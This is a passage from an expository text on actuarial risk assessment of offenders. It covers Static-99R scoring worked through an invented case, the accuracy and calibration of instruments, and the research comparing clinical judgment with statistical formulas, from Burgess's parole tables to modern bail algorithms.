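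Fitting weights to a sample risks overfitting. A regression finds the weights that best suit the people in the sample, so it also fits patterns that arose by chance and won't recur. If researchers test 40 facts that have nothing to do with reoffending, about two will pass the usual threshold of significance (p < .05) by luck, and the regression will give them weight. Real factors that happened to look unusually strong in the sample also get too much weight. As a result, the instrument predicts less accurately in a new sample than in the one used to build it.

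Overfitting is worse when the sample is small and the list of candidate factors is long. OxRIS had about 146 violent reoffenders for each candidate factor, which is probably why its AUC held up on new data. An instrument that counts every factor equally has no fitted weights to overfit, although its developers can still choose the wrong factors.

A Static-99R score is mostly a count of the items that apply, since eight of the ten are worth one point each. The exceptions are earlier sexual offences and age. According to Public Safety Canada's *Static-99R Coding Rules* (2016), Karl Hanson and David Thornton made the original Static-99 by merging two short scales, one Canadian and one English. That version overstated the risk of older men, so *Assessing the Risk of Older Sex Offenders* (2011) derived the Static-99R's age weights from 8,390 men in 24 samples. The new weights improved the ranking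 of the men only slightly, but they brought the predicted reoffending rates for older men much closer to the actual rates.

### Scoring one man on the Static-99R

Reed, an invented example, is 41 on release. He sexually assaulted a woman he had never met. Before that, courts had sentenced him on three separate dates, for indecent exposure to a woman he didn't know, punching a man in a bar, and trespassing at night. He was once married for six years.

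| Item | Reed | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Age at release | 41 (the band from 40 to 59) | −1 |
| Ever lived with a lover for two years | Yes | 0 |
| Non-sexual violence convicted with the current offence | No | 0 |
| Earlier conviction for non-sexual violence | Yes, the punch | 1 |
| Earlier sexual offences | One charge, one conviction | 1 |
| Four or more earlier sentencing dates | No, three | 0 |
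| Any conviction for a non-contact sexual offence | Yes, the exposure | 1 |
| Any unrelated victim | Yes | 1 |
| Any stranger victim | Yes | 1 |
| Any male victim of a sexual offence | No | 0 |
| **Total** | | **4** |

A score of 4 puts Reed in Level IVa, "above average risk". In the workbook's reference group, about 74% of men score lower and 15% score higher. The norms for routine samples, meaning groups of convicted men not selected for high risk, give a rate of new sexual offences of 9.2% within five years, 13.9% within ten and a projected 17.2% within 20. These rates count new charges or convictions, though about half the samples behind the instrument recorded convictions only.

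The workbook has a second table, for men from samples with unusually high risk or need. In that table, a score of 4 corresponds to a five-year reoffending rate of 17.3%. Someone has to decide which group Reed belongs to, and that decision changes his rate about as much as two extra points would.

Age also has a large effect. If Reed had left prison at 39, he would have scored 5, with a five-year rate of 12.8% on the routine norms. At 60, he would have scored 2, with a rate of 4.6%.

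The scoring leaves some room for judgment. Suppose the record of the trespass gives no details, but Reed admits that he was spying on a woman through her window. The manual lets scorers use a credible admission to decide what kind of offence a conviction was for, so the trespass counts as a second earlier sexual offence and his total rises to 5. An admission can't normally add a conviction that isn't in the official record.

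Otherwise the manual tells scorers to follow its rules "even when strict adherence to the coding rules feels silly", because the norms apply only to scores reached using the same rules. If Reed has completed treatment, or threatens to attack someone, the assessor reports that next to the score but doesn't change the score. Audits have found that the most common mistake is adding up the points wrongly.

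Care in scoring seems to matter a great deal. Public Safety Canada describes a study of community supervision officers in which the Static-99R had an AUC of 0.80 for officers who completed every requested assessment and 0.68 for those who sent in incomplete sets. Conscientious officers may differ from their colleagues in other ways, but the gap is larger than most differences between rival instruments.

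### Adding facts that can change

Reed's score consists almost entirely of static risk factors, which treatment cannot change. The VRAG-R, the 2013 revision of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, also consists almost entirely of static factors, but its weights are fitted. According to *An Efficient Measure of Sexual Interest in Children*, which used the instrument, each of the 12 items earns points based on how strongly and in which direction it predicts violent reoffending. Totals range from −34 to 44 and fall into nine bins.

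The original VRAG required a full score on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), on which an assessor rates traits such as glibness and superficial charm. The revised VRAG keeps only the part of the checklist that deals with antisocial behaviour and adds an item on sexual offending. Its developers recommend it in place of both the original VRAG and a related instrument for sexual offenders.

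The Level of Service instruments mix static factors with dynamic ones, which treatment or circumstances may change. The LSI-R has 54 one-point items on topics such as criminal record, work, money, companions, drug use and attitudes. Its successor, the LS/CMI (Level of Service/Case Management Inventory), shortens the list and adds a plan for supervising the person. An officer can score someone again after he finds a job or starts drinking, whereas Reed's convictions will stay on his record permanently.

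Dynamic factors alone do not rank people especially well. *What Works! A Meta-Analysis of General Risk Prediction Instruments* (French, 2021) combined 263 studies with more than a million people. Instruments made up only of dynamic items predicted reoffending less well than instruments with static items or a mixture of both. Part of the case for dynamic items is that a supervisor can use them to decide what to work on.

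They can also sharpen a static score. ATSA, an association of professionals who treat sexual offending, publishes a formula for this in *Obtaining more precise risk estimates from Static-99R STABLE-2007 combinations*. STABLE-2007 is a companion scale of dynamic factors such as impulsiveness, and the formula is

log odds of reoffending = B₀ + 0.215 × Static-99R + 0.0677 × STABLE-2007.

B₀ sets the base rate. ATSA derives B₀ from a Canadian sample in which 7.5% of men with typical scores, 2 on the Static-99R and 7 on STABLE-2007, reoffended sexually within five years. This makes B₀ about −3.42. Reed scored 4 on the Static-99R, so his forecast would be about 8% if he scored 2 on STABLE-2007 and about 18% if he scored 15. One Static-99R point changes the forecast about as much as three STABLE-2007 points.

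### How accurate the instruments are now

*A Systematic Review of the Predictive Validity of the VRAG-R* (Au, Naeem and colleagues, 2026), the most recent review of the instrument, covers 15 studies with 3,932 people in seven countries. The pooled AUC was 0.71 (95% CI 0.67 to 0.75) for any reoffending and 0.72 (95% CI 0.69 to 0.75) for violent reoffending. The result for violent reoffending was very consistent across studies and was the same whether or not the count included sexual offences.

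The VRAG-R's pooled AUC for sexual reoffending was only 0.65, and in the three studies confined to sexual offenders it ranged from 0.56 to 0.63. The VRAG-R is meant to replace a specialised instrument for these men, but the Static-99R, whose manual reports an AUC of 0.69 to 0.70, looks like the better choice for them. Two further studies tested whether the VRAG-R predicted violence inside institutions, and neither found that it did. This is perhaps unsurprising, since a man's history is little help in predicting when he will be violent on a ward.

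Police use quicker tools, for instance to decide whether to detain a man after a domestic assault or how to protect his partner. Ryland, Burghart and colleagues (2025), in *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage*, reviewed 29 studies of 28 such tools, with 256,125 people. Burghart reports a pooled AUC of 0.67 in his summary, *Risk assessment at the policing stage*, but that average includes some health outcomes as well as crime. The AUC was 0.64 in the 18 studies of violence against a partner. Ryland and colleagues conclude that little evidence supports routine use of the existing tools, although some newer ones built on large samples do much better.

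Neither review had much evidence on calibration. Only two of the 15 VRAG-R studies reported testing it, and according to Burghart, the police research contains almost no such data. Au and colleagues rated all 15 studies at high risk of bias, largely because of weak analysis, and found slight signs that small studies with poor results had gone unpublished.

### Norms that don't fit

The percentages are most likely to be wrong when behaviour, policing or the law changes after the makers collect their data. Sexual reoffending is less common in recent samples, and Public Safety Canada calls the Static-99 norms of 2003 obsolete. It prefers the 2009 norms, but warns that even these substantially overstate the risk of men over 60. *Field validity of the STATIC-99 and MnSOST-R among sex offenders* followed 1,928 men for an average of almost five years, after officials had screened them for possible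 confinement beyond the end of their sentences. Their reoffending rates were much closer to the 2009 norms than to those of 2003. An assessor who used the 2003 norms would have given a court too high an estimate of a man's risk when it was deciding whether to confine him indefinitely. The Static-99 also ranked the men less accurately than in most published research.

Evaluators can also use an instrument on a population unlike the one its makers studied. ATSA's *How well does the Static-99R work with Australian Aboriginal men* describes a study in which the AUC was 0.68 for Aboriginal men and 0.78 for other men. The routine norms overestimated the number of reoffenders by 32% among the Aboriginal men and 14% among the others, though chance could explain both overestimates. French's review likewise found weaker prediction for Black and Hispanic groups, but not for Indigenous groups.

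Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner in Canada, took this objection to court. He argued that the prison service had assessed him with actuarial tools that nobody had shown to be valid for Indigenous people. French recounts that Ewert won in 2015 and lost on appeal in 2016. The Supreme Court of Canada then held that the service had failed in its legal duty to take reasonable steps to check the tools. The court did not find that the tools were inaccurate, and the service had neglected to do the research needed to settle that question.

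The usual remedy is recalibration, in which researchers adjust the probabilities to match the rates in the new population and leave the ranking largely unchanged. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* recalibrated OxRec, a relative of OxRIS that was also developed from Swedish data. Among 1,770 people released in England, 31% reoffended violently within a year. The model ranked them reasonably well (an AUC of 0.71), and after recalibration its probabilities matched the observed rates. Recalibration requires local outcome data, which many places that import an instrument don't have.

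### Tests by the people who made the instrument

Developers tend to get better results from their instruments than anyone else does. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, compared studies of nine common instruments, including the Static-99, the VRAG and the LSI-R, covering 104 samples and 30,165 people. Predictive accuracy, measured as an odds ratio, was about twice as high in the studies by the instruments' designers. Doubling an odds ratio from 3 to 6, for example, corresponds to raising both sensitivity and specificity from about 63% to about 71%, which is a large part of the difference between a poor instrument and a good one. Ryland and colleagues found the same pattern in the police tools twelve years later.

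Developers may be better at using their own instruments. They train the scorers, enforce the manual and choose suitable populations, and the officers with complete assessments show how much such care could improve predictions. But this explanation should not reassure a parole board much, because its own staff will probably score more like the scorers in the independent studies.

Some instruments have had no independent test. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* found 27 independent studies covering seven tools. Only the developers had published validations of two others, Ohio's ORAS and the OASys system used in England and Wales. The reviewers found no eligible validation study of another two.

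### Scorers and the side that pays them

A fixed list of items should protect a score from the scorer's loyalties. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and their colleagues had noticed that in real Texas cases the state's experts and the defence's experts gave the same men different scores. That could have happened because lawyers shop for experts who suit them, so the team designed an experiment to rule this out. They report it in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*

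Researchers offered 118 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a free two-day workshop on the PCL-R and the Static-99R, in return for doing paid work later. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that 108 of them came back three weeks afterwards to score case files at $100 each. A lawyer met each expert for 15 minutes, told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the rest that he worked for the defence, and hinted at more work to come. The experts all scored the same files, which came from real past cases. Only four guessed that something was wrong.

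On each of the three main cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher, out of 40, than those who thought they were working for the defence. The team then paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert to mimic a trial. The prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs, while ordinary scoring error would produce a gap that large in fewer than 3%. Neither experience nor specialty made a difference. The team later asked the experts who was most prone to this bias, and they generally named people unlike themselves.

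The Static-99R was less affected. Its scores leaned the same way, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of four cases, according to RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013), a post on a campaign group's blog. This is to be expected, because counting convictions leaves less room for bias toward one side than rating someone's charm does. The Association for Psychological Science points out in *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert's scores shifted. The experts were also under much less pressure than in practice, where they may work with the same lawyers for years.

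Experts can also favour their own side without changing the score. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a 2014 study by Caroline Chevalier, Boccaccini, Murrie and a colleague, which looked at cases about confining men beyond their sentences. Defence experts tended to report the routine norms and prosecution experts the high-risk norms. At Reed's hearing, the two experts could agree on every item and on the total of 4 but still give the court different reoffending rates, 9.2% from the routine norms and 17.3% from the high-risk norms.

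## Unaided judgment and statistical tools compared

A risk score with an AUC of about 0.7 is useful only if it predicts reoffending better than the people who would otherwise decide. Researchers have compared the two since 1928. The early tests were rough, and for decades most of the evidence came from fields other than crime, but later studies have compared them more fairly.

### Burgess and the prison psychiatrists

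Ernest Burgess sorted 3,000 Illinois parolees by 21 facts from their files, such as type of offence, age, work record, father's nationality and size of home town. Schuessler (1955) explains in *Parole Prediction* that a man earned one point for each fact that put him in a category whose members violated parole less often than average. The results below cover 1,000 of the men, presumably those from one of the three prisons in the study.

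| Points | Men | Violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

Two prison psychiatrists also classed men as likely to violate parole, unlikely to violate it, or doubtful. Of the men the first psychiatrist thought unlikely to violate, 85% kept to their parole, but only 30% of those he expected to violate did so. For the second psychiatrist, the figures were 80% and 51%. The violation rate for all 1,000 men was 28.5%, so the men the first psychiatrist expected to violate were hardly more likely to do so than the group as a whole.

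How Burgess's count compares with this depends on the cut-off. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, sets it at ten points, which makes the count right about 86% of its predicted successes and 51% of its predicted failures, so it equals or beats both psychiatrists. Meehl's 1954 book, according to the extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, gives 76% and 69%, which are the figures for a cut-off of seven. With that cut-off the psychiatrists were slightly better at picking successes and much worse at picking failures. In both versions the count made a forecast for every man, while the psychiatrists could set aside the doubtful cases, which were probably the hardest. (Grove and Meehl mention three psychiatrists, but the other accounts have two.)

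The test favoured the count because Burgess worked out which categories were favourable from men whose outcomes he already knew, and then scored the same men. Meehl called this "postdiction". Grove and Meehl think it made little difference, because the sample was large and every factor had the same weight. But other early tables sometimes failed on new cases. One table, built from 5,683 federal prisoners released over a year in 1933–34, gave an erratic pattern of violation rates for 2,838 people released in the following six months.

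It was also harder to improve on the base rate than on the psychiatrists' predictions. Someone who predicted success for all 1,000 men in the table would be wrong about 285 of them. Predicting failure for the 110 men with fewer than seven points, and success for everyone else, gives 243 errors, about 15% fewer. Schuessler reported an average reduction of 16% across 22 published tables and concluded that the method had not greatly reduced uncertainty about how any one person would behave. Counting errors is a harsh measure because it ignores the difference between a 2% risk and a 44% risk. Success is the better guess in both cases, but a parole board would want to know the difference.

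In 1934, Ferris Laune asked several prisoners for their hunches about how 150 fellow inmates would do on parole. He thought that knowing a man well might add something the files lacked. By 1950, researchers could check the hunches for 110 of the inmates. The hunches were slightly less accurate than Burgess's method, and neither did much better than the base rate.

### Reviews across many fields

By 1954 Meehl had found between 16 and 20 comparisons, depending on how strict the criteria are. In all but one, the statistical forecasts were about as good as the clinicians' or better. Grove and Meehl report that the exception should have counted as a tie because its test statistics were inflated.

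Only some of these studies dealt with reoffending, while the others dealt with success in school or training, or recovery from psychosis. Theodore Sarbin, for example, compared two ways of forecasting the first-term grades of 162 students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk put each student's high school rank and aptitude test score into an equation. Counsellors had those two numbers as well as other test results, an eight-page form and an interview. The equation's forecasts had a correlation of 0.45 with the men's grades and 0.70 with the women's. The correlations for the counsellors' forecasts were 0.35 and 0.69, so the extra information did not make them more accurate than the equation.

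Meehl was cautious about what the studies proved. He often knew little about how skilled the clinicians were. Some researchers had tested an equation only on the people they had used to build it. Only five studies gave separate results for each clinician, so the averages in the others could have hidden a few consistently good forecasters.

William Grove and colleagues later searched much more widely for studies and pooled the results in a meta-analysis. Grove and Meehl summarised it in 1996, and the full version appeared in 2000. It covered 136 studies with 617 comparisons, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. For each study, the team took the median difference in accuracy between the two methods and counted anything below a set threshold as a tie. A hit rate of 60% against 50% would just pass, but near the top of the scale a smaller gap is enough, such as 96% against 90%.

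In the 1996 summary, the mechanical method did better in 64 studies, tied with the clinicians in 64, and did worse in 8. Recht quotes 46%, 48% and just under 6% from the full version, which implies that one study counted as a mechanical win in the summary was counted as a tie in the full version. Grove and Meehl argue that ties should count for the mechanical method because it costs less. That is fair when a clerk can replace a meeting of psychiatrists, but less so when someone has to interview the prisoner anyway.

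The conditions mostly favoured the clinicians, who had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. Grove's team excluded comparisons in which clinicians could decline to forecast and the formula could not, unless a "maybe" could serve as a middle rating. Years of training or experience made no real difference to how well clinicians did against the formula. The team had hoped to find areas in which clinicians were better, but the eight studies that favoured them had nothing obvious in common. Grove and Meehl attributed those eight results to chance and the clinicians' extra information.

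Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reached a similar but milder conclusion in 2006. In their most rigorous set of 48 comparisons, statistical methods did better in 52%, clinicians did better in 10%, and the two did about equally well in 38%. Statistical methods were 13% more accurate on average. Viljoen and colleagues note that Ægisdóttir's team described the evidence as "not overwhelming" and asked for "more temperance on both sides".

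Hundreds of papers on risk assessment cite Grove's and Ægisdóttir's reviews in support of structured tools. But according to Viljoen and colleagues, each review included ten or fewer studies of offending, and those tested statistical models that researchers had built for their own use, not the instruments that prisons and courts rely on. In 2014, the legal scholar Sonja Starr argued that there was "no persuasive evidence" that tools forecast reoffending better than judges do, because the vast majority of the studies came from settings such as medicine and business. The reviews do establish that clinicians rarely beat a formula at any kind of forecasting, which is a reason to expect the same with crime, but they do not show how large the difference is for reoffending.

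### Evidence from sexual offending

Sexual offending has a larger literature of its own. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2007), in *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders*, collected 577 findings from 79 samples of offenders, who were followed for an average of more than five years. They divided the assessments into four kinds: unaided judgment, structured professional judgment, scores based on items that had predicted reoffending in the past, and scores based on items chosen from theory.

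Unaided judgment was consistently the least accurate method. Scores built for a particular outcome predicted that outcome best, so a scale for sexual reoffending predicted it better than a scale for violence did. Structured professional judgment (SPJ) fell between these scores and unaided judgment on average, though its results varied considerably. Whether a score's items came from past data or from theory made no significant difference to its accuracy.

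The review may be biased, since Hanson is a co-author of the Static-99 and developers tend to report better results for their own instruments. The review guarded against some of this by including only tests on new samples and only assessments made without knowledge of who had reoffended. More than half of the studies were unpublished, so journals' reluctance to print poor results should have affected the findings less than usual.

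An update to the review appeared in 2009. Viljoen and colleagues report that tools were again more accurate than unaided judgment, regardless of study design, and that the AUC for unaided judgment of sexual reoffending was in the range they call small, 0.56 to 0.64. The Static-99R's manual reports 0.69 to 0.70. But the review took the two sets of figures largely from different groups of people. If the clinicians assessed men who were much alike, or if researchers followed those men for less time, the clinicians would look less accurate than they were.

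### How weak the older studies were

In 2021 Viljoen and colleagues found nine systematic reviews that had compared structured and unaided forecasts of offending, though none had this comparison as its main purpose. They were able to examine 46 primary studies of unaided judgment from these reviews, with 11,174 people in total. About two-thirds of the studies dated from the 1980s or earlier. The team rated 41 of the 46 (89%) at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the design or analysis could have distorted the result.

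Only 12 of the 46 studies compared unaided judgment with a risk assessment tool in the same sample. Another nine compared it with a researcher's statistical model, and 25 did not compare it with any structured method. The 12 direct comparisons generally reported which figure was higher without testing whether the difference could be due to chance.

The studies were presented as tests of assessors' forecasts, but only 15 used the forecasts themselves. In 19, researchers inferred a forecast from a legal decision, counting a recommendation to release someone as a prediction that he was safe. The other 12 used other substitutes, such as a general prognosis or whether a patient had completed treatment.

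These flaws matter most if they all push the result in the same direction, and most of them probably favour the tools. Judges also consider things like jail space, so treating their release decisions as forecasts makes them look less accurate. Researchers usually tested their statistical models on the same people they had used to build them, which inflates the models' measured accuracy. In Mossman's 1994 reanalysis, the average AUC was 0.89 for models tested this way and 0.71 for models tested on new people.

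A less obvious problem is that clinicians can act on their forecasts. In 84% of the studies, clinicians made their judgments as part of their normal work. The structured ratings were always made by researchers, and only for the study. A clinician who thinks a patient is dangerous will try to prevent the violence, perhaps with medication or closer supervision. If this works, the forecast looks wrong. A researcher's score doesn't affect the patient's treatment, so it can't prevent the violence it predicts.

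A few errors had the opposite effect. In four of the studies, clinicians saw standardised psychological test results before making their supposedly unstructured judgments. These errors are too few to offset the rest.

Viljoen and colleagues expected tools to prove more accurate, and five of the six meta-analyses had found a significant difference for at least one kind of offending. They argued that the evidence fell short of the standard medicine applies to a test of a patient's prognosis, not that tools were no better. They announced a new meta-analysis, restricted to direct comparisons, and registered its methods in advance.

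### Tools and people judging the same cases

Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, found 31 studies that compared a tool directly with unaided judgment, with 169 effect sizes and 45,673 judgments of risk. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unaided judgment did. The advantage remained when the team accounted for risk of bias, and it held across populations, settings and ways of measuring the outcome.

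This is the best evidence so far that tools have a real advantage over unaided judgment. It comes from researchers who had earlier been the sharpest critics of the case for tools, and they preregistered their methods, which left them little room to choose a convenient analysis afterwards. The finding concerns total scores, so it supports using the sum of a tool's items but doesn't show that a clinician or judge who adjusts that sum will do as well. The advantage may also be small, because with more than 45,000 judgments even a small difference can be statistically significant.

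Some questions from the 2021 review are harder to settle by pooling studies. A fair test would have the same kind of assessor make both kinds of forecast for the same purpose and give an explicit estimate of risk, perhaps on a ten-point scale. Such tests are difficult to arrange in a working prison or hospital. The 2021 review also found little research on whether tools or unaided assessors are more racially biased. Critics of tools often overlook bias in unaided judgment. Some studies suggest that professionals who rely on their own judgment assume Black youths are more dangerous than white youths and more often attribute their crimes to defects of character. It is hard to tell from arrest records which method is fairer, because police activity affects who has a record. Viljoen and colleagues suggest also using people's own reports of their offending.

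### Laypeople against COMPAS

In a 2018 study, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that people with no training in risk assessment predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial instrument that American courts use. The result seemed to undermine the case for statistical tools. Dressel and Farid recruited the participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave them short descriptions of real defendants.

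But each participant made 50 forecasts and learned after each one whether it was right. Clinicians and judges almost never get this kind of feedback. It could have taught participants which facts to rely on and roughly what share of the defendants reoffended (the base rate). Knowing the base rate seems to help, since Ægisdóttir's team found that clinicians came closer to the statistical methods when they knew it.

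In a new study by Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues (2020), the tools were significantly more accurate than participants who received no feedback. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that laypeople's earlier good performance probably resulted from the study design. They report that another study without immediate feedback also found much poorer human forecasts.

Besides feedback, the participants received facts already selected as relevant, such as age and criminal history, in the same form for every defendant. A judge has to find those facts among police reports, statements from victims and the impressions of whoever interviewed the defendant. Sharad Goel and colleagues, whom Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, call such forecasts "boosted" for this reason. The participants' task fell between unaided judgment and a structured assessment, so Dressel and Farid's result is weak evidence of how well a psychiatrist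 would predict reoffending from a long case file.

The result may reflect the limits of COMPAS more than the skill of the people compared with it. Its vendor publishes little about how it works, but attempts to reconstruct it suggest that it is close to an ordinary weighted sum of items. A review of six pretrial instruments, including COMPAS, found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. A tool near the bottom of that range is not hard to match, especially for people given a clear case summary and constant feedback.

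### Bail judges and the people they jail

In laboratory studies, people and tools perform the same task, but the people are rarely judges and their answers have no real consequences. Records of real decisions don't have these problems, but they have two others.

One known problem is treating judges' decisions as forecasts of reoffending. A judge who jails a low-risk burglar may just think burglary deserves prison. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem, because the analysis leaves out something the judge values.

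The other problem, known as the selective labels problem, is harder to solve. If an algorithm recommends releasing a man whom the judge jailed, researchers cannot tell from the records whether the algorithm was right.

Researchers can estimate a jailed man's risk by assuming that he would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same recorded facts, but this assumption fails if judges respond to things that the records leave out. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac used this method in a simulation of sentencing in Virginia and acknowledged the assumption as a limitation. For example, two men may have the same age and convictions, but one threatens a witness in court, so the judge jails him and releases the other. Because their records are identical, the method underestimates the jailed man's risk by treating it as equal to the other man's. If the algorithm would have released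 him, the method counts that as a safe release, even though he might have reoffended.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) made a better comparison using data on bail decisions, in which judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. The law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be arrested again, which reduced the omitted payoff problem. To deal with selective labels, the researchers relied on the court's random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom were much more lenient than others.

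When cases are randomly assigned to judges, researchers can compare an algorithm with a judge without guessing what jailed defendants would have done. In a hypothetical example, a lenient judge and a strict judge are each randomly assigned 1,000 defendants, so the two groups should be about equally risky. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 150 fail, meaning that they miss their court date or commit a crime. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 120 fail. By jailing 100 more people, the strict judge has prevented about 30 failures. An algorithm then chooses 100 of the lenient judge's 900 releases to jail. Researchers know how each of the 900 behaved because all of them were in fact free. If 45 of the 100 people it picks had failed, the algorithm would have left 800 people free with 105 failures, compared with the strict judge's 120.

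The method doesn't cover defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail. For these defendants, Kleinberg's team ran simulations under a range of assumptions about how much judges relied on information missing from the records.

The algorithm did much better than the judges. Its recommendations could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. It could do this while reducing racial disparities. The judges had particular difficulty with high-risk defendants, whose chance of release hardly fell as their predicted risk rose. Strict judges drew the additional people they jailed from across the whole range of risk, rather than choosing the riskiest of those a lenient judge would release.

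"Crime" here mostly means failure to appear in court, so the figures don't translate directly into reoffending. They also come from a simulation using a model that builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Most instruments in use are much simpler and older, and few draw on as much local data. The study shows how much the judges' decisions could be improved, but an ordinary points scale might achieve only part of that improvement.

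### How large the advantage is

Most pooled AUCs are between 0.56 and 0.64 for unaided judgment and between 0.65 and 0.72 for established instruments. Suppose that 200 people in a group of 1,000 will reoffend, and that a probation service can supervise 200 closely. If it chose them at random, it would include about 40 of the reoffenders. It would include about 57 if it relied on a forecaster with an AUC of 0.60, and about 78 if it used a tool with an AUC of 0.70. (These figures assume that the scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders follow bell curves with the same spread.) With the tool, the service would supervise 21 more reoffenders than with the forecaster, but it would still miss 122 and supervise 122 people who would not reoffend.

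That gap easily disappears if the tool is weak or does not suit the people it is used on. In studies of sentencing instruments with more than 500 people, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75, and the low end of that range is no better than typical unaided judgment. Tables also go out of date. In Illinois, parolees released in 1939 and 1940 violated parole less often at every score than the authorities had expected from a table published in 1938.

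Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed Kleinberg's bail data with looser assumptions about what judges are trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Letting an algorithm make only the decisions where those mistakes occurred gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges. When the algorithm made every decision, whether results improved depended on the relative weight given to avoiding crime and avoiding jail. In a randomised trial of a simpler bail tool, the Public Safety Assessment, the tool's recommendations alone had a higher error rate than judges' own decisions.

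## Why a formula tends to win and what it needs

In most comparisons since 1928, a formula has predicted at least as well as the expert. The Public Safety Assessment is an unusual case, since it made more errors than the judges who received its recommendations. One explanation for the general pattern is that people are inconsistent and make different forecasts from the same facts. Another, from decision theory, is that a rule based on past rates is very hard to beat once everyone agrees to grade forecasts by their average error.

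### Consistency

Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl argued in *Science* in 1989 that formulas have the advantage of consistency. A formula always reaches the same conclusion from the same facts, whereas tiredness, a recent case or the order of the facts can sway an expert. Events with no bearing on reoffending can also affect judges, adding noise to their decisions. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, cite a finding that judges gave juveniles longer sentences after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost.

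Random error lowers accuracy by a predictable amount. Suppose a psychologist's rating of each prisoner is the sum of a sound weighing of the facts and a random error, and that the two parts have equal variance. If the sound part alone has a correlation of 0.40 with later offending, her actual ratings would have a correlation of 0.40 × √½, or about 0.28. Removing the error would raise the correlation to 0.40 without any new information about the prisoners.

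A researcher can remove much of the error by building a model of the psychologist. Suppose she rates 200 prisoners. The researcher then runs a regression to predict her ratings rather than reoffending. This gives the weights that best reproduce her ratings, perhaps half a point for each conviction and a quarter of a point for each broken prison rule. The model applies those weights to new prisoners. Psychologists call this method bootstrapping.

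A model fitted to a person's predictions, without data on who reoffended, usually predicts better than that person. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes 29 clinical psychologists who used a personality test to tell neurotic patients from psychotic ones. For 26 of the 29, the model did better than the psychologist. The one published exception Dawes knew of involved 43 loan officers who judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The loan officers were right about 74% of the firms, and their models about 72%. But some of the financial ratios in the models had very lopsided distributions, and when another researcher rescaled them, 72% of the models did better than the loan officers they were based on.

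Jon Kleinberg's team found the same with bail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, they trained an algorithm to predict both the defendants' behaviour and the judges' decisions. The predicted decisions led to better results than the judges' actual ones, and the team concluded that judges treat noise as signal.

A model of a judge also reproduces the judge's mistakes, however. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2020), a review of the method, describes an early study in which experts rated 500 ears of corn. The experts largely agreed with one another, and a model of a typical expert matched their ratings closely. But the model correlated only weakly with the actual yield, because the experts had put too much weight on the length of the ear. The same could happen in law. *Machine Learning and the Reliability of Adjudication*, a Berkeley dissertation, proposes using statistical models of past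 decisions to guide new ones, and tries one of its techniques on California parole hearings. If a whole board overrates remorse, a model of its decisions will overrate it too, and more consistently than the board does.

### Random and equal weights

Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested whether models of judges did well because the judges had chosen good weights. If so, random weights should do worse. They put all the facts on a common scale and gave each weight the right sign, so that better test scores counted towards better grades, for example. They then drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each of five examples, four of which concerned people. The table gives the average correlation between forecast and outcome.

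| What they forecast | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades (Illinois students judging) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades (Oregon students judging) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

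Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights or better, and equal weights beat both. (The admissions committee's 0.19 in the last row is based on only 23 students.) So the judges' sense of how much each fact mattered added nothing, though they did know which facts to look at and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that "the whole trick" is to pick the right facts and add them up.

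A study of Hodgkin's disease, then incurable, separated the skill of rating individual features from the skill of combining them into an overall judgment. Pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients, rated nine features of each, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' ratings of the nine features modestly predicted survival.

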